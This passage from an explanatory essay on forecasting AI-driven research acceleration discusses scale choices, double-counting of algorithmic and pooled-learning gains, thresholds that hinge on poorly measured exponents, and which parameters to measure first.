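The choice of scale matters less for the condition in the worked example. If a forecaster replaced *A* with its square, the same progress would give β = 0.4 instead of 0.8, as if ideas were much easier to find. But doubling the new measure would increase labour only by a factor of 1.4, so the left-hand side would also fall by half, from 0.90 to 0.45, and the comparison would come out the same. Tadepalli reports his results as ratios for this reason. Forecasters who take β from one study and λ from another should check that both studies use the same scale.

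### Counting the same progress twice

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress from how much less compute a model needs to reach a given score. Part of that reduction comes from better training data, some of which comes from users. A forecaster who takes *A* from such an estimate and then adds *E* counts the learning from users twice.

This mistake can change the forecast's conclusion. In the worked example, the returns to research are 0.75, and pooling raises them to 0.90. A study that could not separate the effect of pooling from the underlying returns would report at least 0.90. Multiplying that by 1.2 for pooling would count pooling twice and give at least 1.08. The forecaster would then predict explosive growth from software alone, when the true figure of 0.90 implies a slowdown. Anyone who extends the AI Futures Model risks this mistake, because the model implicitly assumes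 that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms.

Gains from chips and algorithms also overlap. In a study Tadepalli cites, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales produced a 2,700-fold gain, and all the others together only 2.6-fold. Much of what looks like software progress may therefore have depended on the growth of computing power. A software-only forecast that holds chips fixed but extrapolates the whole gain assumes progress that fixed chips might not have allowed.

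A forecaster can also count delays twice by setting δ to match today's rate of progress and then slowing the forecasting model down for training time. Today's rate already reflects the time it takes to train models and run experiments. Delays should alter the forecast only if they change or matter more as everything else speeds up.

Researchers can address each problem by estimating one variable while holding the others constant. To estimate *A*, they can train old and new algorithms on the same data at several scales. To estimate *E*, they can train the same algorithm with and without what deployed copies have learned.

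### Thresholds near poorly measured numbers

In the worked example, the combined case has a value of 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80. Lowering φ from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces that value to exactly 0.80. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces it to 0.75, which turns explosive growth into a slowdown. No one can currently measure either exponent to within 0.1.

Better measurement would not fully solve the problem, because returns can change later. Ord points out that a process that looks too weak today could strengthen, and one with high returns could weaken. The formulas in the worked example leave this out because they hold every exponent constant.

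Forecasters also cannot easily test the equations on past data. METR thinks backtesting its model on data from before 2026 is probably infeasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025 that the effect the model describes hardly existed. Forecasters should therefore report a range of trajectories and identify which exponents separate the fast ones from the slow ones. A single probability of an explosion is not very informative if changing one exponent by 0.1 can reverse the result.

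### What to measure first

Measuring the rate of efficiency progress should come first. In Tadepalli's analysis, learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth on fixed chips is explosive, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Growth was explosive in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The estimates he draws on range from 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year, and the highest comes from the prices of a small set of open models. AI companies could narrow this range by reporting, with each release, how much inference compute their best models need for a fixed set of tasks and how much research went into each improvement.

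His ranking covers only the inputs in his model, which has no terms for pooling, new chips or experiments. For those, a forecaster can save work by measuring the combinations of parameters that appear in the condition. For example, only the product of η and γ matters for the threshold, so the forecaster doesn't need to know them separately. If ten times as many copies contribute experience for long enough, and each copy ends up 58% more productive, then ηγ is 0.2. If each copy ends up only 12% more productive, ηγ is 0.05, and pooling would hardly affect the forecast.

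Generation times would be easy to collect, since companies already know how long their training runs and release cycles take. These times matter most in forecasts where progress becomes very fast. The value of φ will take longer to learn, because it depends on how chip production responds to AI's earnings over several years. Until then, a forecaster can bracket it by running the model with φ = 0 and with a value high enough to represent wide automation.

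The last step is to connect the equations to work that AI actually does. METR suggests repeating studies of coding uplift as models improve, giving older models the tasks people now give to newer ones, and listing what AI takes over each year. The list would provide evidence about automation, chip earnings and pooled learning if it covered tasks outside research and recorded whether the AI system learned each one from its own training or from what other copies had done.
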